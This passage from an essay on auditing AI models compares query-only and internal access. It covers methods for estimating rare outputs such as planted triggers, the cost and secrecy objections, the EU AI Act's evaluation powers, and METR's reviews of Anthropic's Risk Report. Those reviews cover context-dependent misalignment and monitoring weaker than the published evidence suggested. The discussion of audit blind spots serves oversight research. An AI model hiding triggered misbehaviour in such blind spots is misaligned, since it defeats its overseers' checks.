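Their claim that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box without additional assumptions is too broad. Such queries cannot guarantee the box's behaviour on every input, but random queries do bound the mismatch rate of a fixed, deterministic box under the test distribution. The argument for white-box access is strongest when the harm lies on rare inputs, because that bound is least useful there.

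### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Access to a model's internals can help measure how often it does something very rare. Wu and Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), call this problem low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate the probability that a random input from a given distribution produces a precisely described behaviour. A million random samples will almost certainly contain no example of a behaviour with probability 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰, so they cannot distinguish between those probabilities.

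They studied the simplest version, in which a model always picks its most likely next token and the behaviour is picking one particular token. Some of their methods search for inputs that produce the token and then correct for having searched. For the rarest tokens, these methods often find no such input and estimate the token's probability as zero.

Their main alternative splits the model's internal values, or *activations*, for each sampled input into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, so 10,000 inputs give 100 million combinations. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which they are not, and it tends to overestimate the smallest probabilities.

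Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid the independence assumption by approaching the rare event in stages:

1. Start with a large set of typical activations and score each by how close it comes to producing the target token.
2. Keep the best-scoring ones and record what share they are of the total.
3. Make varied copies of the survivors that still score at least as high.
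4. Repeat until the activations produce the token, then multiply the recorded shares.

If each stage keeps one activation in ten, nine stages reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. Random sampling would need about 3 billion inputs for a 95% chance of seeing such an event at least once.

Parulekar and Liu tested their method on probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ in small models with one, two and four layers. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it was more accurate than the older recombining method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombining method could do better because it tends to overestimate, which a safety auditor might reasonably prefer.

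These methods do not yet solve the auditor's problem. They need a description of the behaviour in advance, which an auditor looking for a planted trigger does not have. The staged method also relies on a fitted description of typical activations, which may not cover those that an unusual trigger produces. Finally, a four-layer model is far smaller than any commercial language model.

### Secrecy, cost and the law

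Developers object that deeper access could leak trade secrets, and a leak could also make the model easier to misuse. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur argue for doing as much as possible with queries. Auditors have limited money, staff and expertise, and can't design a new procedure for every company's training process. A black-box test needs no redesign when the developer changes the model's architecture, and it is cheap enough to repeat often.

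Cen and Alur also argue that a black-box audit is certain to show how the system behaves in real use, but this is true only if the service treats auditors and customers alike. They acknowledge that these audits do not reveal other things, such as developers' intentions and working practices, and recommend adding limited internal access where queries are not enough. They therefore disagree with Casper and colleagues mostly about how much access an audit should start with.

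Casper and colleagues propose several ways to protect developers' secrets. Auditors could send their analysis programs to the developer's servers and receive only the results, so the weights would stay on those servers. Such a system would need careful design, because some results would let the auditor reconstruct the weights. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites, under confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. Developers already accept a comparable risk of leaks when their employees leave for competitors.

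In the European Union, the developer no longer decides alone what access evaluators get. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the category that includes large language models. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model when the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate large-scale risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code, though the article does not mention weights by name. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

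### What reviewers with private information found

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed parts of the *Risk Report* (2026), in which the AI developer Anthropic assessed the risks of its own models. The report distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The second kind resembles a deviation set of rare inputs. One limitation the report lists is that this second kind may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

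For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access to the report's internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think safeguards or alignment training justified the same confidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

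This review does not show how well white-box testing works. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the document and described their review as relatively lightweight. They had more information than a customer who can only send queries, but they did not examine the model's weights.

In November 2026, METR published two further studies based on much more private data. They examined a different risk, that AI could dangerously speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

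The other study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the researchers at METR and Anthropic who had access to it remained uncertain about what it meant.
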